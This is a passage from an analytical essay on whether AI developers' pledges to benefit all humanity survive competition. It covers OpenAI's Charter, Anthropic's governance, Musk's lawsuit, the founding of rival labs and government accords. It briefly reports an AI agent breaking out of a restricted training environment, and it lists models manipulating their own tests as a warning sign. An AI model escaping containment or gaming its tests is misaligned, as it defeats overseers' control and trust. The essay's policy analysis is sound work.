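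In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to have an independent panel of experts decide whether any announcement by OpenAI that it had reached AGI was correct. The stop-and-assist clause has no such neutral judge.

The panel lasted only until 27 April 2026, when the companies announced that Microsoft would keep a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, and that OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft until 2030 whatever progress its technology made. Willison reads this as the end of the AGI clause. OpenAI gained some freedom in return, since the licence is no longer exclusive and the payments are capped. But Microsoft, its largest outside investor, would no longer lose access to the technology if OpenAI reached AGI.

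### A shorter mission and new principles

American charities describe their mission each year in a tax return called Form 990. Gioino compared OpenAI's nine returns and found six changes to the mission. The earliest version included a wish to share plans and capabilities openly, which OpenAI had removed by 2020. In 2022 and 2023, the mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and to distribute the benefits as widely and evenly as possible. The 2024 return, which OpenAI released in November 2025, includes only the aim of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

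Most of the criticism concerned the removal of the word "safely". Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who first noticed the new wording, thought the removal would make it hard to hold the boards accountable for safety. OpenAI replied that it had changed the wording to serve the same goal and still planned to build safe AGI.

The other deletions matter more for cooperation. They removed the statements that OpenAI did not need to make money and would spread the benefits evenly, which a rival worried about what OpenAI would gain by winning would want to know. But the shorter wording wasn't new. OpenAI had used it in its 2018 Charter and, by 2020, in its articles of incorporation, which legally define the charity's purpose. The deletions brought the tax return into line with the legal text, so rivals can learn more from them about what OpenAI wants to emphasise than about what it must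 do.

On 26 April 2026, the day before the new Microsoft deal, Altman published principles that leave out the stop-and-assist clause. Desmarais noticed the omission when comparing them with the Charter. The nearest replacement is an expectation that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. The Charter would instead have had OpenAI step aside for a rival.

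Altman's general explanation was that OpenAI has become a much larger force in the world and has to adapt as it learns. His example was GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI hesitated to release in full because of fears that proved misplaced. He also argued that power should be spread among people rather than held by a few companies with superintelligence. That goal fits badly with the clause, because a merger between two leading laboratories would concentrate power.

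He did not mention the clause, although he promised in the same document to be open about such changes. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026. A competitor could therefore read the Charter, in which OpenAI promises to stop competing, and a newer document that omits this promise, with nothing to explain which one applies.

In OpenAI's statement of 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control over its future, and that every leading laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment. As Constantin describes their two principles, limits on AI's capability relative to people could loosen as safety methods improve, and developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity,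 a score of how well a model predicts text.

The statement doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it. But by OpenAI's own account, which Constantin reports, it had already temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models when an agent broke out of a restricted training environment in September, and the decision hurt its competitive position. A pause like that is better evidence of restraint than another statement of principle, though outsiders can't easily tell how much OpenAI gave up.

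In 2018, OpenAI treated a competitive race as the danger, but in November 2026 it wrote that commercial competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. These views can both be true, but a company that sees competition as a safeguard has less reason to promise to stop competing.

### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years, sued over its move towards profit. He accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business without his knowledge. His case could have established whether a donor who gave money because of a benefit pledge could enforce that pledge in court.

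On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury in Oakland found that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its original promises. Its verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day (OPB, 2026, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*).

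OpenAI had argued that Musk had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment (Free Press Journal). Musk said he would appeal and complained that the court had never ruled on the substance of the case. He may struggle, because the date by which he should have sued is a question of fact, and the judge said substantial evidence supported the jury (Fortune, 2026).

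Time limits on lawsuits are a particular problem for pledges about the distant future. OpenAI moved away from its original form over about a decade, in steps that each looked fairly modest. A donor who sued after the first step might have had trouble proving harm, but waiting until the harm was obvious might have meant suing too late. An attorney general who supervises a charity continuously is in a much better position than a donor who must choose one moment to sue.

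Musk was also an awkward defender of the principle, because his own company xAI, which competes with OpenAI, quietly gave up its status as a Nevada benefit corporation in 2024, while he was suing OpenAI for abandoning its founding mission.

### Anthropic's trust and its dropped promise

Anthropic wrote its pledge into its certificate of incorporation, which defines the company's public benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The company also set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to hold it to that purpose when the purpose conflicts with profit.

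Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026, and the filing showed how this arrangement would work in a listed company. *Fortune* described it that month in an article on the company's dual-class shares. The trust elects a majority of the board, and trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock. On almost all other matters, the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the vote through a single share owned by their joint company, so outside shareholders will have very little say. The co-founders lose that control if fewer than three of them remain in the joint company for 90 days.

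This protects Anthropic from pressure by investors to go faster, which is what changed OpenAI. The founders have also each pledged to give away 80% of their shares, so they have less to gain financially from winning, but they can give the shares away without losing their votes. A rival who fears what Anthropic's leaders would do with superintelligence therefore has to trust seven founders and a handful of trustees, under rules that can still be amended.

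The structure did not prevent Anthropic from weakening its best-known safety promise. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It changed the policy in February 2026. According to the law firm Cravath (2026), which describes the policy's commitments as public but non-binding, Anthropic no longer promises to unilaterally delay potentially dangerous work if it believes it lacks a significant lead over a competitor.

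Anthropic's reason was that if one careful developer paused, the world could become less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that stopping would not have helped anyone while competitors were racing ahead.

This argument has some merit, since a company that stops has less influence over the others and may lose customers to a more careless one. But under the new condition, the promise no longer applies when nobody has a significant lead, which is when the pressure to cut corners is strongest. A pause by one company may also do more good than Anthropic suggests. In Gan's model, a laboratory that slowed down alone still made the race noticeably safer, partly because its two rivals then slowed down as well. However, the model assumes that the laboratories are equally careful, while Anthropic's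 argument is about rivals that are less careful.

Google gave a similar explanation when it dropped one of its own pledges. Its 2018 AI principles said it would not develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. Google removed that pledge in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika wrote at the time that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead.

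OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all cited competitors when they loosened a commitment. OpenAI's and Anthropic's promises were supposed to withstand competitive pressure, and neither company claimed that the original worry had gone away. Both now prefer promises that would bind everyone. OpenAI argues that without shared rules, cautious laboratories will be left behind, and Anthropic gave a similar reason for no longer promising to pause alone.

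### How well companies keep their word

The most systematic evidence is about promises on safety rather than on benefiting humanity. Between 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing and securing their models and reporting their limitations. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) used a detailed rubric to score each company on what it had publicly disclosed.

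OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies scored lowest on protecting their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. They averaged 17% on that commitment, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure, so they may be unfair to companies that act without publicising it, especially on security, where companies have good reason not to publish their defences. But rivals usually have only public information too, so a promise kept in secret reassures them little more than a broken one. OpenAI's first place shows that a company can do well on specific, checkable commitments while revising its larger promises about profit and competition.

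Pledges that include a number can be checked more precisely. In 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to a new "superalignment" team, which would work on controlling AI much smarter than people. Four people who worked on or closely with the team told the *New Yorker* that the team received between 1% and 2%. One researcher said that most of this was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. The researchers thought that OpenAI was keeping better hardware for work that made money, which the company disputes.

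Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, called the promise "a pretty effective retention tool". When he complained, the chief technology officer reportedly told him that the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024. Some employees seem to have relied on the promise for months before discovering that OpenAI was not keeping it, even though they had better access to the facts than any competitor would have.

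### Which promises lasted

The promises that survived commercial pressure usually had a stronger legal form than those that didn't, but legal form alone does not explain why they survived.

| Promise | Legal form | Whose agreement a change needed | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A charity controls OpenAI | Charity law, and since 2025 an agreement with California | OpenAI's, with two attorneys general able to object | Kept, with largely overlapping boards |
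| OpenAI's investors have capped returns | Contracts with investors | OpenAI's and the investors' | Removed in 2025 |
| Microsoft loses its rights when OpenAI reaches AGI | Commercial contract | OpenAI's and Microsoft's | Ended in April 2026 |
| OpenAI will stop and assist | Published Charter, which investors agreed in 2019 to put first | OpenAI's | Still published in August, but missing from the new principles |
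| OpenAI's safety team gets 20% of computing power | Announcement | OpenAI's | Reportedly never delivered |
| Anthropic serves humanity's long-term benefit | Certificate of incorporation | The board's and shareholders' | Kept |
| Anthropic will pause alone if necessary | Company policy | Anthropic's | Dropped in February 2026 |

The profit cap and the AGI clause were both in binding contracts, but neither survived, because the parties could agree to change them and stood to gain from doing so. Investors had no reason to enforce a limit on their own returns. The charity's control of OpenAI lasted longer because two attorneys general, who had no shares in the company, could object to ending it. Requiring the consent of someone who would not profit from a change therefore seems to protect a benefit pledge more than making it legally binding does.

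Anthropic's public benefit purpose may have survived simply because it is so general that the company has not needed to change it, even while dropping its promise to pause.

Formal control can also be weaker than it looks. In November 2023, OpenAI's charity board used its strongest power and dismissed Altman. He was back within days, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* attributes this to Microsoft, an investor and supplier, and to staff whom OpenAI could not replace. Almost all of them had threatened to leave, and without them the charity would have had little influence over AGI.

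Employees had used the same power before, to opposite effect. In OpenAI's early years, its executives discussed playing governments off against each other to raise money, so that each would fear being the one that hadn't paid. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said Brockman's aim was to set up a prisoner's dilemma between nations. Brockman has said he wasn't serious. According to the *New Yorker*, the company dropped the plan after several employees talked about quitting.

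Staff may therefore be the most effective enforcers of a benefit pledge so far, at least while they are hard to replace and believe in the mission. They also own shares, which by 2026 were worth far more than when OpenAI was a small charity, and which will keep their value only if their employer succeeds.

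## Whether promises to serve everyone bring in more competitors

A pledge to benefit everyone could start a race between AI developers, even though it is meant to ease one by giving them less to fear from each other. A group that distrusts the leading developer can found a rival and sincerely argue that humanity needs a more trustworthy winner. OpenAI began much like this, and some of its founders and staff later left to start competitors.

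### How a pledge could start a race

Suppose that a developer with no serious competitor can take its time and has a 10% chance of causing a disaster. A group of researchers values a disaster at 0 and its own success at 100, but values the leader's success at only 40 because it distrusts the people in charge. If the group founds a rival, it has a 30% chance of finishing first, but both developers hurry, which raises the chance of disaster to 25% whoever wins. The expected value to the group is 36 if it stays out and 43.5 if it enters, so it enters. For someone who trusts both developers equally and values either one's success at 80, the new company lowers the expected value from 72 to 60.

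The researchers would stay out if they valued the leader's success at more than 60, so a believable pledge from the leader could prevent the race. If they don't believe it, they can make the same pledge themselves and compete.

A single group that wrongly decides the leader is dangerous can add a competitor to the race. If ten groups could afford to enter, and each had an independent 10% chance of making that mistake, there would be a 65% chance of at least one new competitor. Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse. In the 2013 race model, extra teams can cancel the benefit of lower enmity between teams.

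A pledge also helps the newcomer compete. Researchers may accept lower pay for a good cause, and donors may give money without expecting a return. The pledge can also make founders feel obliged to move fast. Founders who only want profit might settle for a profitable second place, but those who think the leader's victory would be a catastrophe for humanity will find it hard to justify any delay.

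### OpenAI and the fear of Google

Musk's lawsuit made many of the OpenAI founders' emails public. On 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that almost definitely no one could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". In the same short email, he suggested competing through a Manhattan Project for AI, in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and staff would earn start-up-style rewards if it worked.

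In June he added that a foundation would use the technology "for the good of the world". Five people would decide what that meant when it wasn't obvious, and he proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. An outsider could reasonably have asked why these five were safer than Google.

Musk's fear was largely about what Google was trying to build and who would control it. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind, the London laboratory Google had bought two years earlier, was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He has also said that OpenAI exists because Google's co-founder Larry Page did not take AI safety seriously. The two had argued about whether it would matter if machines replaced people, and Page reportedly called Musk a "specieist" for siding with humans.

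OpenAI's founders openly discussed how their purpose would help them compete. Greg Brockman hoped to enter the field as a neutral group and shift the conversation towards humanity winning rather than any one company, which he thought was the best way to become a leading research institution. Musk told Altman that the whole point of the launch announcement was to attract talented people. When the founders heard that DeepMind was about to offer their recruits much more money to stay away, Altman reported that the team was in high spirits because DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side. In 2018 Brockman called the moral high ground OpenAI's biggest tool.

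Even OpenAI's openness was partly meant to attract recruits. In January 2016 someone warned Musk that publishing AI research freely could make the world less safe. Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, replied to his colleagues that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that "Open" meant everyone should share the benefits, and that it was fine not to share the science. He added that sharing it was right for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Musk agreed with Sutskever.

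OpenAI needed money as well as a mission. It first offered its founding team salaries of $175,000, then raised them by $100,000 the day after it launched. One researcher it wanted was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook and hesitated over the pay cut. Donors had no prospect of a return, but according to OpenAI's account in Fortune (2024), Musk still gave the nonprofit less than $45 million and other donors gave more than $90 million. Musk had wanted to announce a $1 billion commitment so that OpenAI wouldn't sound hopeless compared with Google and Facebook.

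He also wanted OpenAI to move fast. Two months after the launch, he asked for "a high sense of urgency" and a significant result within six to nine months. By the end of 2018, he was writing that OpenAI needed billions of dollars a year immediately or should give up. The founders had come together because they feared Google, and that fear also gave them a reason to seek the investors who later weakened the founders' promises.

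### The same fear among the founders

In 2017 the founders discussed turning OpenAI into a company. Musk wanted clear control at the start, though he said this would change quickly as the board grew. He expected to have about a quarter of the influence on a board of 16.

Sutskever and Brockman did not trust Musk to give up control. On 20 September they wrote to him that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", a phrase ABC News highlighted in *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. They said OpenAI's goal was to avoid "an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind could create one, so they thought it was a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator himself. In the same email they told Altman they didn't understand why he cared so much about being chief executive.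 They also admitted that the prospect of financial returns had influenced their own decisions.

Nine minutes later, Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying. He left the board in February 2018.

All four men supported the same pledge, but it did nothing to reassure them about each other because it left open who would be in charge. Their dispute was also partly about shares and job titles. If people who worked together every week could not trust each other with control, a competitor reading their public statements had even less reason to trust them with it.

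### Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence

Dario Amodei left OpenAI in 2020, partly because he thought it was putting speed and commercial products ahead of safety, ArcaMax reports. Yet he and OpenAI's leaders professed nearly the same goal. Anthropic, which he co-founded, gives a reason for building AI that closely resembles the one in Altman's first email. It calls its work a "calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming regardless, safety-focused laboratories should be at the frontier. That argument is meant to reassure people about safety, but kouteiheika, a Hacker News commenter, quotes it with scorn and fears that the rich and powerful will keep the technology to themselves.

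Musk founded xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training more powerful AI systems for six months. He complained that OpenAI had become a closed, profit-seeking company and was training its AI to be politically correct, and he promised an AI that would seek the truth. His stated objection was mostly to what OpenAI was aiming for, though he also had a personal grievance and a commercial interest.

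Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, seven months after he and other OpenAI directors dismissed Altman. Its founding announcement did not criticise OpenAI. It promised that the company would build only one product, a safe superintelligence, and would protect its work from short-term commercial pressure. The company planned to advance AI's abilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, and it raised $1 billion within about three months without a product to sell. Sutskever's reputation as a scientist might have attracted that money whatever he promised.

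| Company | Main developer its founders distrusted | Reason they gave | What the distrust mostly concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2015 | Google | AI was coming anyway, and no single company should control it | The target, and also safety |
| Anthropic, 2021 | OpenAI | OpenAI was putting speed and commerce first | Safety |
| xAI, 2023 | OpenAI and Google | AI should seek the truth | The target |
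| Safe Superintelligence, 2024 | None named | Commercial pressure distracts from safety | Safety |

OpenAI is the only clear case of founders using a promise to serve everyone as their main argument for entering the field. Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence mainly promised to be more careful, so a fairer or more precise goal at OpenAI would probably not have kept Amodei or Sutskever there.

### Whether they would have started anyway

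The emails are better evidence of motive than a press release, because the founders did not write them for the public. But the founders were also trying to persuade each other. Altman wanted Musk's support, and an appeal to fear of Google was likely to get it. Few people tell a future partner that they want fame or power. The published emails also contain little about joining DeepMind to make it safer, an obvious option for someone who cared only about the outcome. The founders may have wanted to build AGI themselves before they found a good reason to do it.

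Other companies didn't need such a reason to compete. Google and Facebook were already spending heavily on AI in 2015, and xAI later raised billions of dollars without promising to benefit all of humanity. Once language models became profitable, several well-funded developers would probably have competed regardless of what anyone had promised.

The pledge probably had more effect on when the race intensified. As a charity, OpenAI could not have raised its first donations without a public purpose, and some of its early staff gave up much higher pay. Without those donations and staff, OpenAI might have started later or not at all, and its release of ChatGPT in 2022 pushed Google to hurry. This account is plausible, but nobody can test it.

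The three later companies are weaker evidence than they seem, because former OpenAI leaders started all of them and the pattern may reflect the quarrels of one small group. The cases we can see are also a biased sample. If a group trusted the leader's pledge and decided not to compete, there would be no company and no court-published emails to show it. To measure the overall effect of benefit pledges, we would need to count those groups too.

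### Whether a careful newcomer helps

Amodei argues that a careful company can improve how its competitors behave. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy published safety methods and adopt responsible practices to attract staff. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its practices, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

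There is some evidence that AI companies copy each other's commitments. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within about eight months. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of its broad set of tests. But in the same index, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all received failing grades. Companies can also copy each other in dropping commitments. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026.

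More competitors might also stop any one developer from dominating. Brockman made this argument in 2016, suggesting that many AI agents of similar ability could keep a bad actor in check. It is a good argument if progress is gradual enough for rivals to stay close. But if a lead of a few months could become permanent, an extra competitor changes who might dominate and gives everyone another reason to hurry.

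Amodei acknowledges part of this problem, writing that a company has more influence over others when it leads, but that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy and says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. His evidence is mostly his own experience of recruiting. Showing that the improvement in safety outweighs the added speed would require a comparison with a world without Anthropic.

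### The November 2026 statement on Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, a day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, the Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first, although the company itself warns that people could lose control of such systems and that the technology could concentrate power in a few hands. It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that suits it. It concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" and that people must reject its attempt to amass power "in the name of the greater good".

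The signatories disagree about much else. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) lists AI safety researchers, supporters of open-source AI, and accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. Oliver Hart and Lawrence Lessig signed, as did Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised xAI on safety. Some of Anthropic's critics therefore have ties to its competitors, though these ties don't make the charges false.

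Some of the charges are easy to support. Anthropic did drop its promise to pause alone, and it does work on AI that helps to build AI. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned and said that the two companies cared more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026). The lobbying charge is harder to judge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes a leaked bill drafted by the company as stronger than a rival proposal in some ways and weaker in others. He doubted that the bill was better than no law, because it would have overridden so many state laws. Overall, he thinks Anthropic may be the best of the available developers and still not good enough.

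Amodei partly answers the accusation in explaining why Anthropic stays at the frontier. He writes that a Race to the Top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are large, and that safe development is possible. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe development was impossible.

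Amodei does want everyone to slow down. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI's growing ability to build its successors had drastically sped up progress since the summer and could outpace people's ability to control it. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and asked for coordinated limits on the pace of progress, first among companies in democracies and then with other governments. In November he proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, which the statement accuses Anthropic of racing towards.

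These proposals would set Anthropic back less than pausing alone would. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning when Amodei called for restraint, and objects to letting the industry regulate itself. If every company slows by the same amount, the leader keeps its lead, which gives rivals a reason to suspect the proposal. Altman and Musk both welcomed it, however.

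Nate Soares of MIRI, who signed the statement, sets a more demanding standard in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (writing as So8res, 2026). He isn't sure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because you expect to do it more safely than your competitors, but he thinks anyone who does so must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. By that standard, a company that enters the race because it distrusts the others should put as much effort into ending the race as into winning it. Amodei's essays are a step in that direction, but he justifies continuing in the meantime much as Altman did in 2015, by arguing that someone will build the technology and it should not be the people he fears most.

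## Governments as rivals and as guarantors

AI companies often name another country as the rival that prevents them from slowing down. *Against racing to AGI* points out that Altman and Amodei have both argued that a more democratic world depends on democracies building AGI before authoritarian states do. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg published Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, which asks whether superintelligence will belong to a few institutions or empower everybody. According to Rendall and colleagues, the same statement stresses "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". A Chinese developer could reasonably read the statement as a promise to benefit everyone once the United States has won.

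### National aims and universal language

The American government openly aims to win the AI race. Its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) is officially titled "Winning the Race" and calls victory for the United States and its allies "imperative". When a reporter asked Trump in September 2026 whether the industry should slow down, he answered that the country was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, as Superville and Tang (2026) report in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*.

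China's government speaks more often of shared benefits, at least to foreign audiences. At an Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Xi Jinping called for development that benefits all and for "open, fair, just and nondiscriminatory" cooperation, according to Xinhua's *Xi chairs APEC meeting, calls for building Asia-Pacific community* (2026). In July he had announced a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Xiong calls a public good in *Riding the wave of innovation* (2026).

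Its plans for the Chinese economy are more competitive. A 2017 government plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and the Communist Party's October 2025 proposals for the next five-year plan called for taking the lead in applied AI. Leading in applications is a different goal from reaching superintelligence first. *Against racing to AGI* cites a 2025 review that found no good evidence, in public rhetoric or in investment, that China was racing to AGI. Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) mentions that the head of Alibaba announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

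A government can want to win and sincerely believe that its victory would be best for everyone, much as OpenAI's founders believed about themselves. Its rival won't share that belief, so talk of benefiting all of humanity does little to reassure anyone abroad. Such talk can also serve a national interest. China, for example, has an obvious reason to call for cooperation without discrimination after years of American restrictions on its purchases of advanced chips.

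### When the state directs the project

At best, a benefit pledge binds the company that made it. It does not bind a government that takes control of the company's work.

A government can take some control of an AI developer without owning any of it. In June 2026 the Trump administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. Anthropic's mission did not change, but the government had overruled the company on who could use its best models.

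A U.S. president could use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to order a company to put government contracts first. Seizing an AI laboratory would be harder. When President Truman took over the steel mills in 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. But Congress could grant that authority, and federal law would override the state charity law that protects OpenAI's mission. Chinese law already requires companies to assist with state intelligence work.

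After a government takeover, Anthropic's trustees might still elect directors and OpenAI might still publish its Charter, but officials would decide what purposes the AI served. Those officials answer to one country's voters or to its ruling party.

Even a pledge that everyone believes is therefore worth less to a foreign rival. Suppose again that enmity is 0.1 towards a developer that keeps its pledge and 1 towards one that doesn't. Two developers in different countries trust each other completely, but each sees a 40% chance that the other's government will take over and ignore the pledge. Enmity then rises from 0.1 to 0.46. In the 2013 race model, with µ at 0.5 and nobody's capability known, the risk of disaster rises from zero to 46%. The prospect of a takeover matters much less between two American companies, because the same government would control either one.

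A takeover that merged a country's laboratories could also remove some competition, because there would be fewer teams and perhaps no private shareholders hoping to win. But enmity between national projects may be stronger than between companies. If five companies with an enmity of 0.4 became two national projects with an enmity of 0.9, the risk in the same model would fall only from 75% to 72%.

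### The White House accord

Governments can also support a pledge in ways companies can't, such as by demanding records, punishing cheats and binding firms that refuse to sign. Company employees sought some of this in *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to help build the tools to slow AI down if necessary, Fortune (2026) reported.

By then the government was already testing models. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In August the administration finished a voluntary review framework but did not publish it. According to Fortune, the framework reportedly includes a 30-day review during which a company's own staff would have limited access to the model. This limit could matter a good deal to competitors,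 since a developer can pull ahead by using its newest model for research before release. But competitors would have to trust the government running the review, and foreign competitors have little reason to do so.

The most prominent agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six executives signed on 29 September 2026. Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for all AI. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI, Zuckerberg for Meta, Sundar Pichai for Google and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House lunch that day but did not sign. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of controls and audits for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models.

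| Layer | Who is responsible | What they should do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | The company | Monitor models' abilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop them from hacking other systems |
| Internal checks | A separate team in the company | Make sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems |
| Outside assessment | An independent auditor or evaluator | Judge whether the controls work |
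| Board oversight | An independent committee of directors | Receive reports from all the others and see that problems get fixed |

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no penalties or new legal requirements. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord leaves companies free to define the scope of their own oversight. Outside audits are the most promising layer of oversight, but an auditor who depends on the company for work may hesitate to criticise it. American accounting had this problem until Congress set up a public board to inspect auditors after the Enron scandal, but the accord has no equivalent.

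The accord also sets no limit on speed, although Amodei had called for one less than three weeks earlier. A company could maintain all four layers and still train new models as fast as it liked. Gan doubts that the audits change the incentive to race. On the day of the signing, Trump promised never to "stifle" the technology (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*). Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

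The accord's only phrase about who should benefit is in its stated purpose, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes as a positive future "for the American people and the world". The four layers do not require anyone to share anything, and a company could pass every audit while building an AI that served only its owners.

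### Agreeing on conduct instead of aims

Leaving out the question of aims probably helped to get the signatures. Musk had spent years in court accusing OpenAI of betraying its purpose, yet he and Brockman could agree that models should not break into other people's computers. Two feuding neighbours can likewise agree not to light bonfires during a drought, because neither has to think better of the other and each can see the other's smoke.

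In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes building an international pact this way. She doubts the two countries will soon agree on surveillance, censorship or the values AI should serve, but neither gains if an AI escapes control or helps someone build a biological weapon. They could agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, models manipulating their own tests, or unusual jumps in computing power. If danger grew faster than safeguards, both would slow or pause specified work. Wagman accepts that nobody can verify compliance perfectly, and aims to make cheating likely enough to be noticed, and its consequences serious enough, that complying is the better choice.

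She comes from a field that works somewhat like this. She chaired a group at the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering. The task force publishes lists of countries that fall short of those rules, and banks elsewhere then treat business with those countries as riskier. The United States and China are both members.

The two governments have made a small start on AI. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Such a channel does not require a shared view of what AI is for. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that they also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November.

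Conduct is easier to check than aims, but still not easy. *Against racing to AGI* notes that the large computer clusters used for advanced models are relatively easy to monitor, but that inspections could expose secrets and more efficient methods could one day make large clusters unnecessary.

Rules on conduct also leave each side with its original reason to cheat. Suppose that secretly breaking the rules would raise a country's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, and that inspectors would catch it 60% of the time. If the country values its own victory at 100 and its rival's at 10, cheating gains it 18 on average, so the penalty for being caught must be at least 30 to deter it. If it values its rival's victory at 60, cheating gains it only 8, and a penalty of about 13 is enough. A believable benefit pledge would make a rival's victory more acceptable, and so make a pact on conduct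 easier to enforce, even if the pact never mentioned the pledge.

Good conduct can even alarm a rival. An audit showing that an AI reliably obeys its owner would ease concerns about accidents, but it would worry anyone who fears the owner.

### When restraint serves each country by itself

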